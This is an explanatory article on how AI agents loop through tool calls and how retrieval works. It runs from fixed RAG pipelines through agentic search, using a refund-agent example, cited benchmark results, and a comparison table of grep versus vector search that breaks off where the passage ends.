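# Retrieval and tool use in AI agents: how the loop of perception, reasoning, action and feedback works and where it fails

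## What makes a system an agent

Most people who build AI agents now use the term to mean a language model that runs in a loop with software through which it can act. The model reads the situation, writes a request for an action, such as a search, a database lookup or a payment, and reads the result before it writes the next request. Programming is the most visible use in 2026. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) names Devin, Claude Code and Codex as products that diagnose and fix faults across whole code bases. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) adds customer service and data analysis. Research prototypes cover a wider range of uses. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 108 papers, lists drug discovery, clinical support and teams of robots. Simon Willison,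 a programmer who writes about these tools, reports that the company Andon Labs has an AI running a café in Stockholm and earlier had one running a shop in San Francisco.

An agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses its next action, using the results of earlier actions, until it stops. "Chooses" here means that the text the model produces determines what happens next; it doesn't imply that the model has a mind. In most software, code written in advance determines the next step.

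### The model and the harness

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. Willison, in *How coding agents work*, gives the example "the cat sat on the ", which becomes 3086, 9059, 10139, 402, 290 and 220. The model uses these numbers to compute which token is likely to come next, and "mat" is nearly certain. The software adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this step many times to produce a long answer. Images are also fed in as tokens.

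A model's weights, the internal numbers set by training, normally stay the same once training ends. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the trained model as a function without memory. Anything new has to arrive through the input, including earlier messages in the same conversation. Willison explains that each call to the model keeps nothing from the previous one, so a chat program sends the whole conversation again with every new message. The text and images that the model can read at one step make up its context window, which has a maximum size in tokens. A model that finished training last spring has no information about an order that a customer placed yesterday. If the order is missing from the context window, the model may well invent a plausible one.

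A bare model also only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around it, builds the context, carries out the model's requests and returns the results. In Willison's example, someone asks about the weather in San Francisco. The harness has already put a note in the context that the model can request a forecast by writing get_weather and a city name. The model writes this request, which is known as a tool call. The harness finds it in the text, runs the matching program and adds the result, "61°, Partly cloudy", to the context for the next call to the model.

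*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, sums this up as Agent = Model + Harness and dates the spread of the term "harness engineering" to February 2026. As a practical example, Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent. Its developers substantially improved its results on a benchmark of real software faults by redesigning its interface to the computer while keeping the model fixed.

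Accounts of what belongs in a harness differ. Guo and colleagues list six jobs: observation, context, control of the loop, action, stored state, and verification. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) names only one, giving the model all the useful context at each step and none that is irrelevant or misleading. This covers what a harness does for the model but seems too narrow to cover its effects on the world. For example, a payment limit guards against wrong payments but doesn't improve the model's context. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) treats control as a separate condition, alongside a loop, tools and context management. To meet it, a harness needs at least one limit or check that works whether or not the model obeys instructions. Macedo also notes that testers and benchmark builders use "harness" differently, for a program that runs a system through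 set tasks and grades the outcome.

### Which systems count

People used the word "agent", and disagreed about its meaning, before language models existed. In the 1990s it mostly meant programs that followed hand-written rules, which Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe as robust in the situations their designers foresaw but brittle in others. Reinforcement-learning agents instead learn by trial and error, using a numerical reward to learn which actions lead to reward in each state. They do very well on particular control tasks but need a lot of new data for each new task. From 2022, pretrained language models began to replace the rules or the learned policy, starting with systems such as ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. One model could now attempt tasks it had not been specifically trained for. Agreement on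 what "agent" means came later still. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, collected 211 definitions before settling on a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

Five cases show where the boundary falls.

| System | What settles the next step | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A thermostat | A fixed rule about temperature | An agent only in the older, wider sense |
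| A chatbot that always searches once before answering | Code | Workflow |
| A script with five model calls in fixed order | Code | Workflow |
| A chatbot that may search if it chooses | The model's output | Agent, if it may search again after reading the results |
| A coding agent that runs until the tests pass | The model's output | Agent |

*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines an autonomous agent as a system that senses an environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat is an agent under this definition, because switching on the heating changes the next temperature reading. A payroll program is not, because its output does not normally alter its later input and because it runs once and then waits for someone to call it. The thermostat therefore has a closed loop, but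 it has no language model and no freedom to choose what to do next.

The chatbot that always searches uses a language model, but the model doesn't choose the steps there either. This pattern, retrieval-augmented generation in a fixed pipeline, is a workflow because ordinary code fixes the order of steps and the model only fills them in. *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, draws this distinction between workflows and agents. The script with five calls is also a workflow. It may draft, check, shorten, translate and format, but code fixes that order just as it would fix a single call.

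A chatbot that can search is the hard case. Anthropic treats a model with search, tools and memory as a building block for both workflows and agents, so access to a tool does not settle whether a system is an agent. If the harness allows one search and then requires an answer, the model makes only one decision and there is no loop. If the harness returns the results and the model can then search again, rephrase the query or answer, the system meets the definition, although it is a very simple agent.

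The coding agent counts as an agent because the model's output determines whether it next opens another file, searches the code, edits something or runs a single test. A programmer could instead write a script that asks a model for a patch, runs the tests, pastes the errors into the next prompt and repeats until the tests pass. That script has a loop, feedback and a stopping condition, but it is still a workflow because the code fixes every step. Hugging Face's *Workflow vs. Agent* makes the same distinction, based on whether a script or the model controls the system while it runs, regardless of whether there is a loop. The coding agent is still an agent even though the tests, rather than the model, end the run. Many agents also stop at a maximum number of steps.

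Other definitions would move the boundary. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) counts a single model call as the degenerate case of an agent, which works in a formal scheme but would make every chatbot an agent in ordinary use. Van Duijn and colleagues require an agent to learn from experience. The coding agent qualifies if that includes using earlier results within the same run, but many working agents don't if it means a lasting change in the system. OpenAI's definition is the loosest, describing an agent as a system that can work independently on the user's behalf. Willison (2025) reports it from a press pack, where another writer, Swyx, had spotted it. It is open to the same objection that Franklin and Graesser raised to a similar IBM definition in the 1990s, when they asked whether "some degree of independence" would include a payroll program that called itself on a certain day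 of the month.

The label matters for testing because an agent's designer usually can't list the possible orders of steps before the system runs, as a workflow's designer can. The agent's designer can still list the available tools and the limits on them.

### A refund agent at work

Customer support is one of two uses that Anthropic singles out as especially promising, with tools that pull up order histories and help articles and issue refunds. An invented example of this kind will serve throughout. An online shop runs a refund agent with four tools: it can search the shop's policy pages, look up an order, issue a refund, and write to the customer. One complete run goes like this:

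1. Observation: a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.
2. Action: search the policy pages for "damaged on arrival". Observation: the shop gives a full refund within 30 days of delivery.
3. Action: look up order 4417. Observation: one kettle, £42, delivered nine days ago, no earlier refund.
4. Reasoning: the claim and the date fit the policy, so the refund should be £42.
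5. Action: refund £42 to the original card. Observation: the payment service has accepted the request.
6. Action: look up order 4417 again. Observation: the order now shows a refund of £42.
7. Action: tell the customer that the money is on its way, and stop.

The full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations is the run's trajectory. The second lookup adds little overhead and can reveal that the payment service accepted a request but failed to complete it.

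A workflow could have produced exactly this trajectory. The two designs would behave differently if line 3 returned "no such order". The agent might search under the customer's email address, if the lookup tool allows it, or write back to ask for the right number, even though nobody programmed that branch. It could also guess at a different order and refund that one. Anthropic advises using the simplest design that works and keeping agents for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps or fix the path in advance. If nearly every request resembled the cracked kettle, the shop would do better with a workflow, which would be cheaper and more predictable.

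### The loop in symbols

Researchers often write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the agent reads only some of the facts that matter. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends on its present state and the present action, and on nothing earlier. The published versions differ in detail, but five lines are enough for one step $t$:

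$$o_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t, a_{t-1})$$

$$c_t = U(c_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

$$z_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

$$a_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t, z_t)$$

$$s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The hidden state $s_t$ is everything in the world that is relevant to the task. For the refund agent, it includes the order database, the true status of the payment, and whether the kettle arrived cracked. The observation $o_t$ is what the agent receives after its previous action $a_{t-1}$, such as a database record or an error message, and $O$ gives the probability of each possible observation. At the first step, before any action, $o_t$ is the customer's message.

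The context $c_t$ is the content of the context window, and $U$ is the harness's rule for updating it. The simplest rule appends each new item to the end; others shorten, summarise or discard items. The reasoning text $z_t$ is whatever the model writes before it acts, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each possible continuation. $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", so two runs from the same starting point can diverge. The action $a_t$ is a tool call or a final answer that ends the run. $T$ is the world's response, which produces the new state $s_{t+1}$.

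An observation can be wrong, since a policy page can be out of date and a customer can lie. A probability $O$ allows for both, whereas Arunkumar and colleagues' definition of the observation as a subset of the true state does not. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) adds a step that matters more in practice, in which the harness checks the model's proposed action before carrying it out. In the refund agent, this check could stop any refund larger than the price of the order. The five lines above include the check in $T$.

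A textbook decision process also has a reward, a number that scores each state or action. Both surveys leave it out of their description of the loop. The refund agent receives no score while it works, and its goal is a few sentences of instructions in $c_t$. The equations therefore describe the agent's behaviour without implying that it maximises anything.

The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they do not change during the run. Any information the agent gathers must be kept in $c_t$ or stored where the harness can retrieve it, and a poorly designed $U$ can lose it. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a working harness in which this update is easy to see. The harness assembles the conversation so far, calls the model, and either delivers the final answer or runs the requested tool. After each tool result, it compresses the context if its length exceeds a threshold.

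Outside documents can enter $c_t$ in two ways. The harness can fetch them as part of $U$, before the model writes anything, or the model can request them through an action, as the refund agent did when it searched the policy pages.

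## Retrieval in a fixed pipeline

The name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). In a fixed pipeline, the harness runs the same search steps for every question before the model writes anything.

### From documents to passages

Most of the work happens before any customer writes. Code splits each document into chunks, short passages that the pipeline can fetch separately. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. Fixed lengths are easy to program but can separate a rule from its exception, so that "full refund within 30 days" ends one chunk and "except sale items" begins the next. Longer chunks keep more of the surrounding text, but take up more of the context window and each mix several subjects. Many pipelines let neighbouring chunks overlap as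 a compromise.

A separate neural network, called an embedding model, then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The pipeline stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the pipeline embeds it too and looks for the nearest stored vectors. Nearness is usually measured by the dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Most current models produce vectors of length 1, so the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing a question with 21 million vectors one by one is slow, so Lewis and colleagues used an approximate search, which follows links between neighbouring vectors and examines only a small part of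 the index, but occasionally misses a match.

Embeddings can be poor at exact strings such as order numbers and product codes. Many pipelines therefore also score chunks by keyword, usually with BM25, a formula from the 1990s:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q}\text{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,d)$ is the number of times the query word $w$ occurs in chunk $d$, and $\text{IDF}(w)$ is larger for words that few chunks contain. The constant $k_1$ limits the benefit of repeating a word, and $b$ corrects for the length of the chunk, $|d|$, relative to the average length $L$. A search for "4417" works well, but a search for "cracked" doesn't match a policy page that only uses "damaged".

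The two methods produce scores on different scales, so a pipeline that uses both usually merges their rankings instead of their scores. In reciprocal rank fusion, a chunk gets $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in each list (60 is a common choice of constant). A chunk that comes first in one list and fourth in the other gets 1/61 + 1/64, or 0.0320. A chunk that comes second in both gets 0.0323, so it ranks higher.

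A reranker can then reorder the shortlist. It reads the question and a candidate chunk together, whereas an embedding model processes each alone. It can detect that a chunk mentions kettles but is about descaling them, but it is slow. On software engineering tasks, *Not All RAGs Are Created Equal* (2026) measured under 10 milliseconds for BM25 and 815 milliseconds for the reranker.

Finally, the pipeline pastes the top $k$ chunks into the context along with the question. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, ran a hybrid pipeline of this kind, without a reranker by default, over 11,612 chunks of a Minecraft wiki. With $k=5$, it returned the chunk that held the answer for 91% of the answerable questions. When the first search misses that chunk, a fixed pipeline can't search again. According to *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), an account of a system for regulatory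 compliance, the only remedy is to raise $k$, which adds cost and delay to every question.

### The original formula

Lewis and colleagues treated the choice of passage as uncertain and averaged over it:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k}p_\eta(z\mid x)\;p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the answer, and $z$ is a retrieved passage, unlike $z_t$ in the loop equations, which was reasoning text. The retriever gives each passage a weight $p_\eta(z\mid x)$, proportional to the exponential of the dot product between the question and passage vectors. The language model reads the question and the passage and gives the answer a probability $p_\theta(y\mid x,z)$. A variant sums over passages separately for each token, so one answer can draw on several passages.

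"Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks" describes a system trained on pairs of questions and answers, with no labels to show which passage was the right one. Training increased the weight of passages that made the correct answer more likely. It adjusted the question encoder and the 400-million-parameter language model, BART. The passage encoder and the index stayed fixed, because re-embedding Wikipedia during training would have taken a lot of computation. The system still relied on labelled passages indirectly, since its retriever started from DPR, an earlier retriever trained on them.

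On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions, the system gave exactly the expected answer 44.5% of the time. An earlier system that copied its answers from retrieved passages scored 41.5%, and an 11-billion-parameter model without retrieval scored 36.6%. Replacing the learned retriever with BM25 cut the score on the development questions from 44.0% to 31.8%. BM25 did slightly better at checking factual claims, which are full of names.

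Most current pipelines omit the sum over passages. They put all $k$ passages into one context and have the model write a single answer, so the retriever's weights affect the answer only by determining which passages are included and in what order.

### When the nearest page is the wrong one

Suppose the shop changed its policy last year and nobody deleted the old page. The old policy allowed claims for damaged goods within seven days of delivery, and the current one allows 30. The customer with the cracked kettle writes nine days after delivery. Her message becomes the vector (0.6, 0.8, 0). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but three are enough to show the problem.

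| Page | Vector | Dot product with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated refund policy | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Current refund policy | (0, 1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Shipping page | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.36 |

With $k=1$ the agent reads only the outdated page and refuses a valid claim. The search worked as designed, because the old page may be closer to the customer's wording and the score doesn't depend on which policy is in force. Setting $k=2$ brings in the current page, but the formula still gives the old one more weight, 0.54 to 0.46. If the model always follows the passage it is given, a refusal is still the more likely answer. A reranker may not help, since both pages are relevant. The shop needs to delete the old page or filter by date before it searches.

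Lewis and colleagues measured the effect of a stale index in an experiment meant to show how easily an index can be updated. They listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and built an index of Wikipedia for each date. When the index and the leaders were from the same date, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. With the 2016 index, it named 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly.

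### What one vector can represent

Better embeddings might seem to be the answer to most retrieval errors. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that there is a limit. Take $n$ documents and suppose that every possible set of $k$ of them should be the top result for some query. Each document in the set has to score higher than each document outside it by at least $2\gamma$. Then the number of dimensions $d$ must satisfy

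$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The proof compares volumes. Every set needs its own query vector. For any two sets, each contains a document the other lacks, so the required margin forces their query vectors to be at least $2\gamma$ apart. Balls of radius $\gamma$ around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius $1+\gamma$. That ball has $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ times the volume of each small one, so there can be at most that many sets.

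For a million documents and $\gamma=0.1$, the bound is 12 dimensions for pairs, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Web-scale search mostly uses fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest research embeddings have around 4,096. No user wants every possible set of 1,000 pages, but Weller and colleagues reply that searches with several conditions are becoming more common and can pick out almost any set. An example is "cracked on arrival, paid by card, delivered late".

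The LIMIT test set has 50,000 short documents listing what invented people like, and 1,000 simple queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query has exactly two correct documents, drawn from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every possible pair in that group. The best embedding models found less than about 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. On a version with only the 46 documents, none could reliably place both correct ones in the top 20. Training on similar examples barely helped.

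The theorem doesn't explain these scores. Weller and colleagues also fitted vectors directly to the correct answers, with no language involved, and 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents. The models they tested have between 1,024 and 4,096, so a suitable arrangement of vectors exists, but the models fail to produce it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that also attribute the difficulty of LIMIT to something other than geometry, such as the large number of distracting documents or general failures of learning. It adds that embedding models often do far worse on realistic benchmarks, too, than their document vectors would allow. Scores on LIMIT did rise with the number of dimensions, but the bigger obstacle seems to be training a model to give the question a suitable vector.

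Other methods do better on LIMIT, but each has a weakness. BM25 scored almost perfectly until Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the 46 documents with synonyms. Its score then fell by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models. A model that stores several vectors per text did much better than the single-vector models but was far from solving the task. According to its title, *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) proves that such models can represent more in principle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, read all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries at once and got every one right. This supports the usual division of labour, in which a search that needs little compute makes the shortlist and a model that reads the text reorders it.

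### Relevant but insufficient

A pipeline can also return passages that are on the right subject but don't contain the answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) use a question that asks which famous laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the 404 "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage about mistyped addresses and deleted pages is highly relevant but doesn't help answer the question.

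*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The definition deliberately leaves out whether that answer is true, because a working system has no answer key to check against. The shop's outdated policy page is therefore sufficient context, and a check for sufficiency would let it through. Telling the model to abstain when the context is misleading may not work either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this by replacing the correct answer in one passage with a plausible wrong one and mixing that passage with four that contained no answer. It found that prompting small models to abstain failed under these conditions.

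Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context in 115 question-context pairs was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, matched 93% of these labels, so they used it to label three larger sets of questions. In one set, whose questions require combining several facts, 55.4% of the contexts were insufficient. They then sorted several models' answers into correct, wrong and abstained.

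Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is expected, since a model that now has the answer should give it, though Joren and colleagues present the drop as a loss of caution. Wrong answers are better evidence of lost caution. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The second figure probably covers harder questions, which would account for some of the increase, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to difficulty alone.

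A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose correct answers. The larger models still got 35–62% of those questions right, partly from what they had learned in training and partly by guessing between two options. Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a chosen threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions answered by 2–10% for several models, but not for Gemma on the hardest set.

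These results come from 2024 models, and newer evidence partly conflicts with them. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on 300 questions about features that reached the Minecraft wiki only after the date of their index, with 700 answerable questions for comparison. In 38 of 40 configurations, a single round of retrieval made the models admit more often that they lacked the answer. The difference in design probably explains much of the conflict. Joren and colleagues' questions all have answers, so abstaining is never ideal if retrieval works, whereas it is always the right response to Thakur and colleagues' 300.

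But their results also show a drawback to improving the pipeline. Retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the rate of correct abstention, and so did rewriting the query and reranking the results, for all 12 models tested. Letting the model request more rounds of search also lowered it. One common error was to deny that the thing in question existed. Asked about copper horse armour, which was missing from the index, one model replied that it was not a recognised item and so gave no protection. Similarly, a refund agent could tell a customer that a returns scheme launched yesterday does not exist.

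A model may notice that it lacks necessary information and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that models sometimes do this, though it tested under-specified questions rather than retrieval. The opposite error is also common. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), some models abstained even though the passages contained what they needed. Google now builds a sufficiency check into a commercial product. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* claims up to 34% better accuracy than standard RAG, but this is the company's own figure and covers the whole system, including its repeated searches.

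### Do long context windows make retrieval unnecessary?

Early versions of GPT-3.5 could read about 4,000 tokens at a time. GPT-5.5 can read 1.05 million, according to Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*. So why not load every document and leave the model to find what it needs? For this to replace retrieval, four things have to be true:

1. All the documents fit in the context window.
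2. The model makes use of whatever in them bears on the question.
3. The cost is acceptable.
4. Everyone who asks a question may see everything in the context.

Whether a whole collection fits in a model's context window depends on its size. A small shop's policy pages would fit easily, but its order history might not. Hamilton and colleagues asked two small models with windows of 400,000 tokens 162 safety questions about three factory machines. The three manuals took up about 248,000 tokens, and to stay within the window they left out the safety regulations that the original question set had also drawn on. The version of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used has 2.1 billion words, which is 2,000 times the window of GPT-5.5 even at one token per word.

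With the full manuals in context, the models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly, against 65.4% with embedding-based retrieval. Some of the answers marked wrong with the full manuals were justified replies that the manuals didn't settle the matter, which the grading model penalised. In 27 cases, retrieval led to the right answer and the full manuals did not, while the reverse happened in 52. Loading everything removes retrieval errors, but the model can still make its own, since models tend to lose accuracy as their context grows.

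Other comparisons have mixed results. *LongR* (2026) reports that a model trained to find evidence in long inputs beat several retrieval systems on a benchmark of long documents, but some of those systems used models without that training, which may explain part of the gap. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which retrieval beat giving the model the full document once the retrieved passages were kept in their original order. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for such differences: long contexts suit evidence spread across many documents, and retrieval suits evidence concentrated in a few places. A refund rule is usually one line on one page, so this explanation would favor retrieval for finding it.

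Cost is the weakest part of the case for putting full manuals in the context. Hamilton and colleagues estimate that each question costs 11.8 cents with the full manuals and 0.45 cents with retrieval, a 26-fold difference. They assumed full price for every token each time, so a discount for repeated input would narrow the gap. Response times were about the same. An agent costs more to run this way because the model reads its whole context again at every step. The refund run for the cracked kettle had five tool calls. With 248,000 tokens of manuals in the context, those five steps would take 1.24 million input tokens, or about 93 cents at the price of the larger of the two models. *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* reports a similar experience with its compliance system, where larger context windows helped but selecting passages remained necessary.

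Hamilton and colleagues loaded the same manuals for every question, so their experiment did not test access rights. The shop's order database contains other customers' names and addresses, and anything in the context can end up in a reply. Code can restrict a search to the records of the person asking before the model reads anything. A long-context system could also load only the permitted records, but selecting documents by rule is a simple form of retrieval.

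The refund agent's shop could reasonably use both methods. It could load the policy pages whole, if there are only a few, and fetch orders one at a time by number. Hamilton and colleagues suggest a similar approach for small manufacturers, using retrieval by default and loading the full documents when confidence is low or the evidence is scattered. Loading every policy page would still put last year's version next to the current one, so someone has to delete the old version whichever method the shop uses.

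## Retrieval under the model's control

In agentic retrieval, unlike in a fixed pipeline, the model writes its own queries and can search again after reading the results. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, give four properties that a system needs before it counts as agentic in this sense:

1. Iterative control: the model's output governs a loop that can take several steps before the final answer.
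2. Dynamic retrieval: the model writes each query at run time, based on what is in its context by then.
3. Tool-mediated interaction: search is a function that the model can call, alongside its other possible actions.
4. State persistence: earlier results and reasoning remain available later in the run.

Some early systems searched again each time they had generated a fixed number of tokens. A system that searches after every 50 tokens, using those 50 tokens as the query, has state persistence because everything it has written and fetched stays in the context. It has dynamic retrieval only in a weak sense, because the query changes as the text grows but code copies it from the text. It lacks iterative control and tool-mediated interaction because a counter starts each search and the model can neither request nor skip one, so it is a workflow regardless of how many times it searches.

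A method called FLARE comes closer, because it searches when the model assigns a low probability to the words it is about to write, so the timing depends on the model's uncertainty. Mishra and colleagues still class this as "active" rather than agentic retrieval, because it fills gaps during a single pass of writing and can't discard a bad result and try another query. *A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a different three-part test to 18 methods. Only the paper's own system clearly passes all three parts, so the test may partly describe that system.

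### A question that one search can't answer

Suppose the shop also sells goods from forty outside sellers, each with its own return period. A customer asks how long he has to return the toaster in order 5120, which works but doesn't suit him. The answer is on a page headed "Halden Home: returns within 14 days", which mentions neither toasters nor order 5120. His message is about equally close to all forty sellers' pages, so a pipeline that fetches five of them would probably miss the right one. An agent can look up the order, read the seller's name and then search for "Halden Home returns". Researchers call this a two-hop question, because the first result supplies the words for the second search.

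Du and colleagues examined the first 100 wrong answers from a fixed, single-search pipeline on each of two sets of multi-hop questions. In 27 cases on one set and 36 on the other, the answer was in the collection but the search had missed it.

The agent must make four decisions to reach an answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on all four, using 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents.

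The model may answer without searching if it learned a typical return period, such as 30 days, in training. In this test, Qwen3-32B, an open model, averaged fewer than one search per question despite instructions to use the search tool, while GPT-5 averaged about 22.

When Chen and colleagues used each full question as a single query, the 100 nearest documents contained 48% of the evidence that people had marked as relevant. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries for the same embedding model, its searches returned at most 109 documents per question on average but found 79% of that evidence. Since the number of documents is nearly the same, the gain must come mostly from better queries.

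The model must judge whether the evidence it has retrieved is sufficient. A search for "Halden" might also return the page of a different seller, Halden Outdoor. Du and colleagues found that 82 of their agent's first 100 errors on one set were reasoning mistakes made after several searches. Most often, the model had read the passage with the answer but was distracted by other information. A model's stated confidence may not help it catch such mistakes. In Chen and colleagues' test, calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 9% for GPT-5 but 55% for GPT-4.1.

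**When to stop.** Mishra and colleagues describe the whole task as a trade-off between the quality of the answer and the cost of reaching it:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(y,y^*)-\lambda\sum_{t}C(a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's way of choosing actions, $R$ scores the answer $y$ against an ideal answer $y^*$, $C(a_t)$ measures the time and tokens used in step $t$, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much that use counts against the score. Under this rule, the agent should search again only if the expected gain in $R$ is greater than $\lambda C(a_t)$. Working agents stop when the model writes an answer or the harness reaches its step limit, without calculating this tradeoff.

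Stopping too early seems to be the more common error on hard questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B made about 2 searches per question at its low reasoning setting and answered 13% correctly. At the high setting, it made about 24 searches and answered 35% correctly, though longer reasoning may account for some of the gain. The refund agent usually needs only two searches, and a third mostly adds delay.

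### Training a model to search

The first methods to mix searching with reasoning left fewer of these decisions to the model. IRCoT, from 2023, alternates in an order set by code between a step of written reasoning and a search based on that step. Self-RAG, from the same year, fine-tunes a model on examples so that it inserts special tokens into its text. These mark when to fetch a passage, whether the passage is relevant and whether it supports what the model wrote. Lin, Wu and colleagues argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) that handwritten prompts and supervised examples both limit a model's ability to find better strategies on its own.

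Three papers from March 2025 (*Search-R1*, *ReSearch* and *R1-Searcher*) train models to search by trial and error. The model receives a question with a known answer, then reasons, sends queries to a search engine and reads the results until it gives a final answer. As *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025) explains for Search-R1, the search engine is part of the training environment, and the reward typically depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so nobody has to label good queries.

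*ReSearch* turns these rewards into changes in the weights with a method called GRPO. The model tries the same question $G$ times, and attempt $i$ receives the score

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Suppose one of four attempts at the toaster question gives the right answer and earns 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. Training then makes the text of the successful attempt more likely, including its search queries, and the text of the failures less likely. If all four succeed or all four fail, there is no difference to learn from.

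The method is crude because one score covers the whole attempt. A correct guess gets the same reward as a well-researched answer, and a good query in a failed attempt counts as a failure. When the reward depends only on correctness, $\lambda$ is zero, so unnecessary searches are not penalized. The method still works fairly well on the kind of questions used in these papers. *Search-R1* reports average relative gains of 41% and 20% over RAG baselines for two models, where a rise from 30% to 42% correct would be a relative gain of 40%.

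The gains did not carry over to harder questions. In Chen and colleagues' test, a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 made 1.7 searches per question and got 10.4% right, the same score as Qwen3-32B, which has no such training. Qwen3-32B answered 83% correctly when given all the documents with the evidence, so its main weakness was searching. Search-R1 may have learned to stop early because one or two searches were enough for its training questions.

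Later work changes the reward or the search tool. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses detailed grading criteria to train research agents, whose long reports have no single correct answer. *GrepSeek* (2026) trains a model to search by exact text matching. The model beat the other systems in the paper's comparison, the strongest of which was Search-R1.

### Exact matching or embeddings?

If a model can rephrase its query and try again, it may not need a sophisticated search engine. Grep, a Unix program, prints the lines of a file that match a pattern and needs no index. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compares grep with vector search, which uses embeddings, on 116 questions from LongMemEval. Each question concerns facts scattered through a chat history of 39 to 66 sessions, most of them irrelevant to the question.

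They ran five models in their own harness, Chronos, and in the command-line agents of the three companies that make the models, for ten pairings of model and harness. The harness either put the search results straight into the context ("inline") or wrote them to a file that the model had to open or search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Harness and model | Grep, inline | Grep, file | Vector, inline | Vector, file |
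|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| Chronos, GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| Chronos, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 81.9 |
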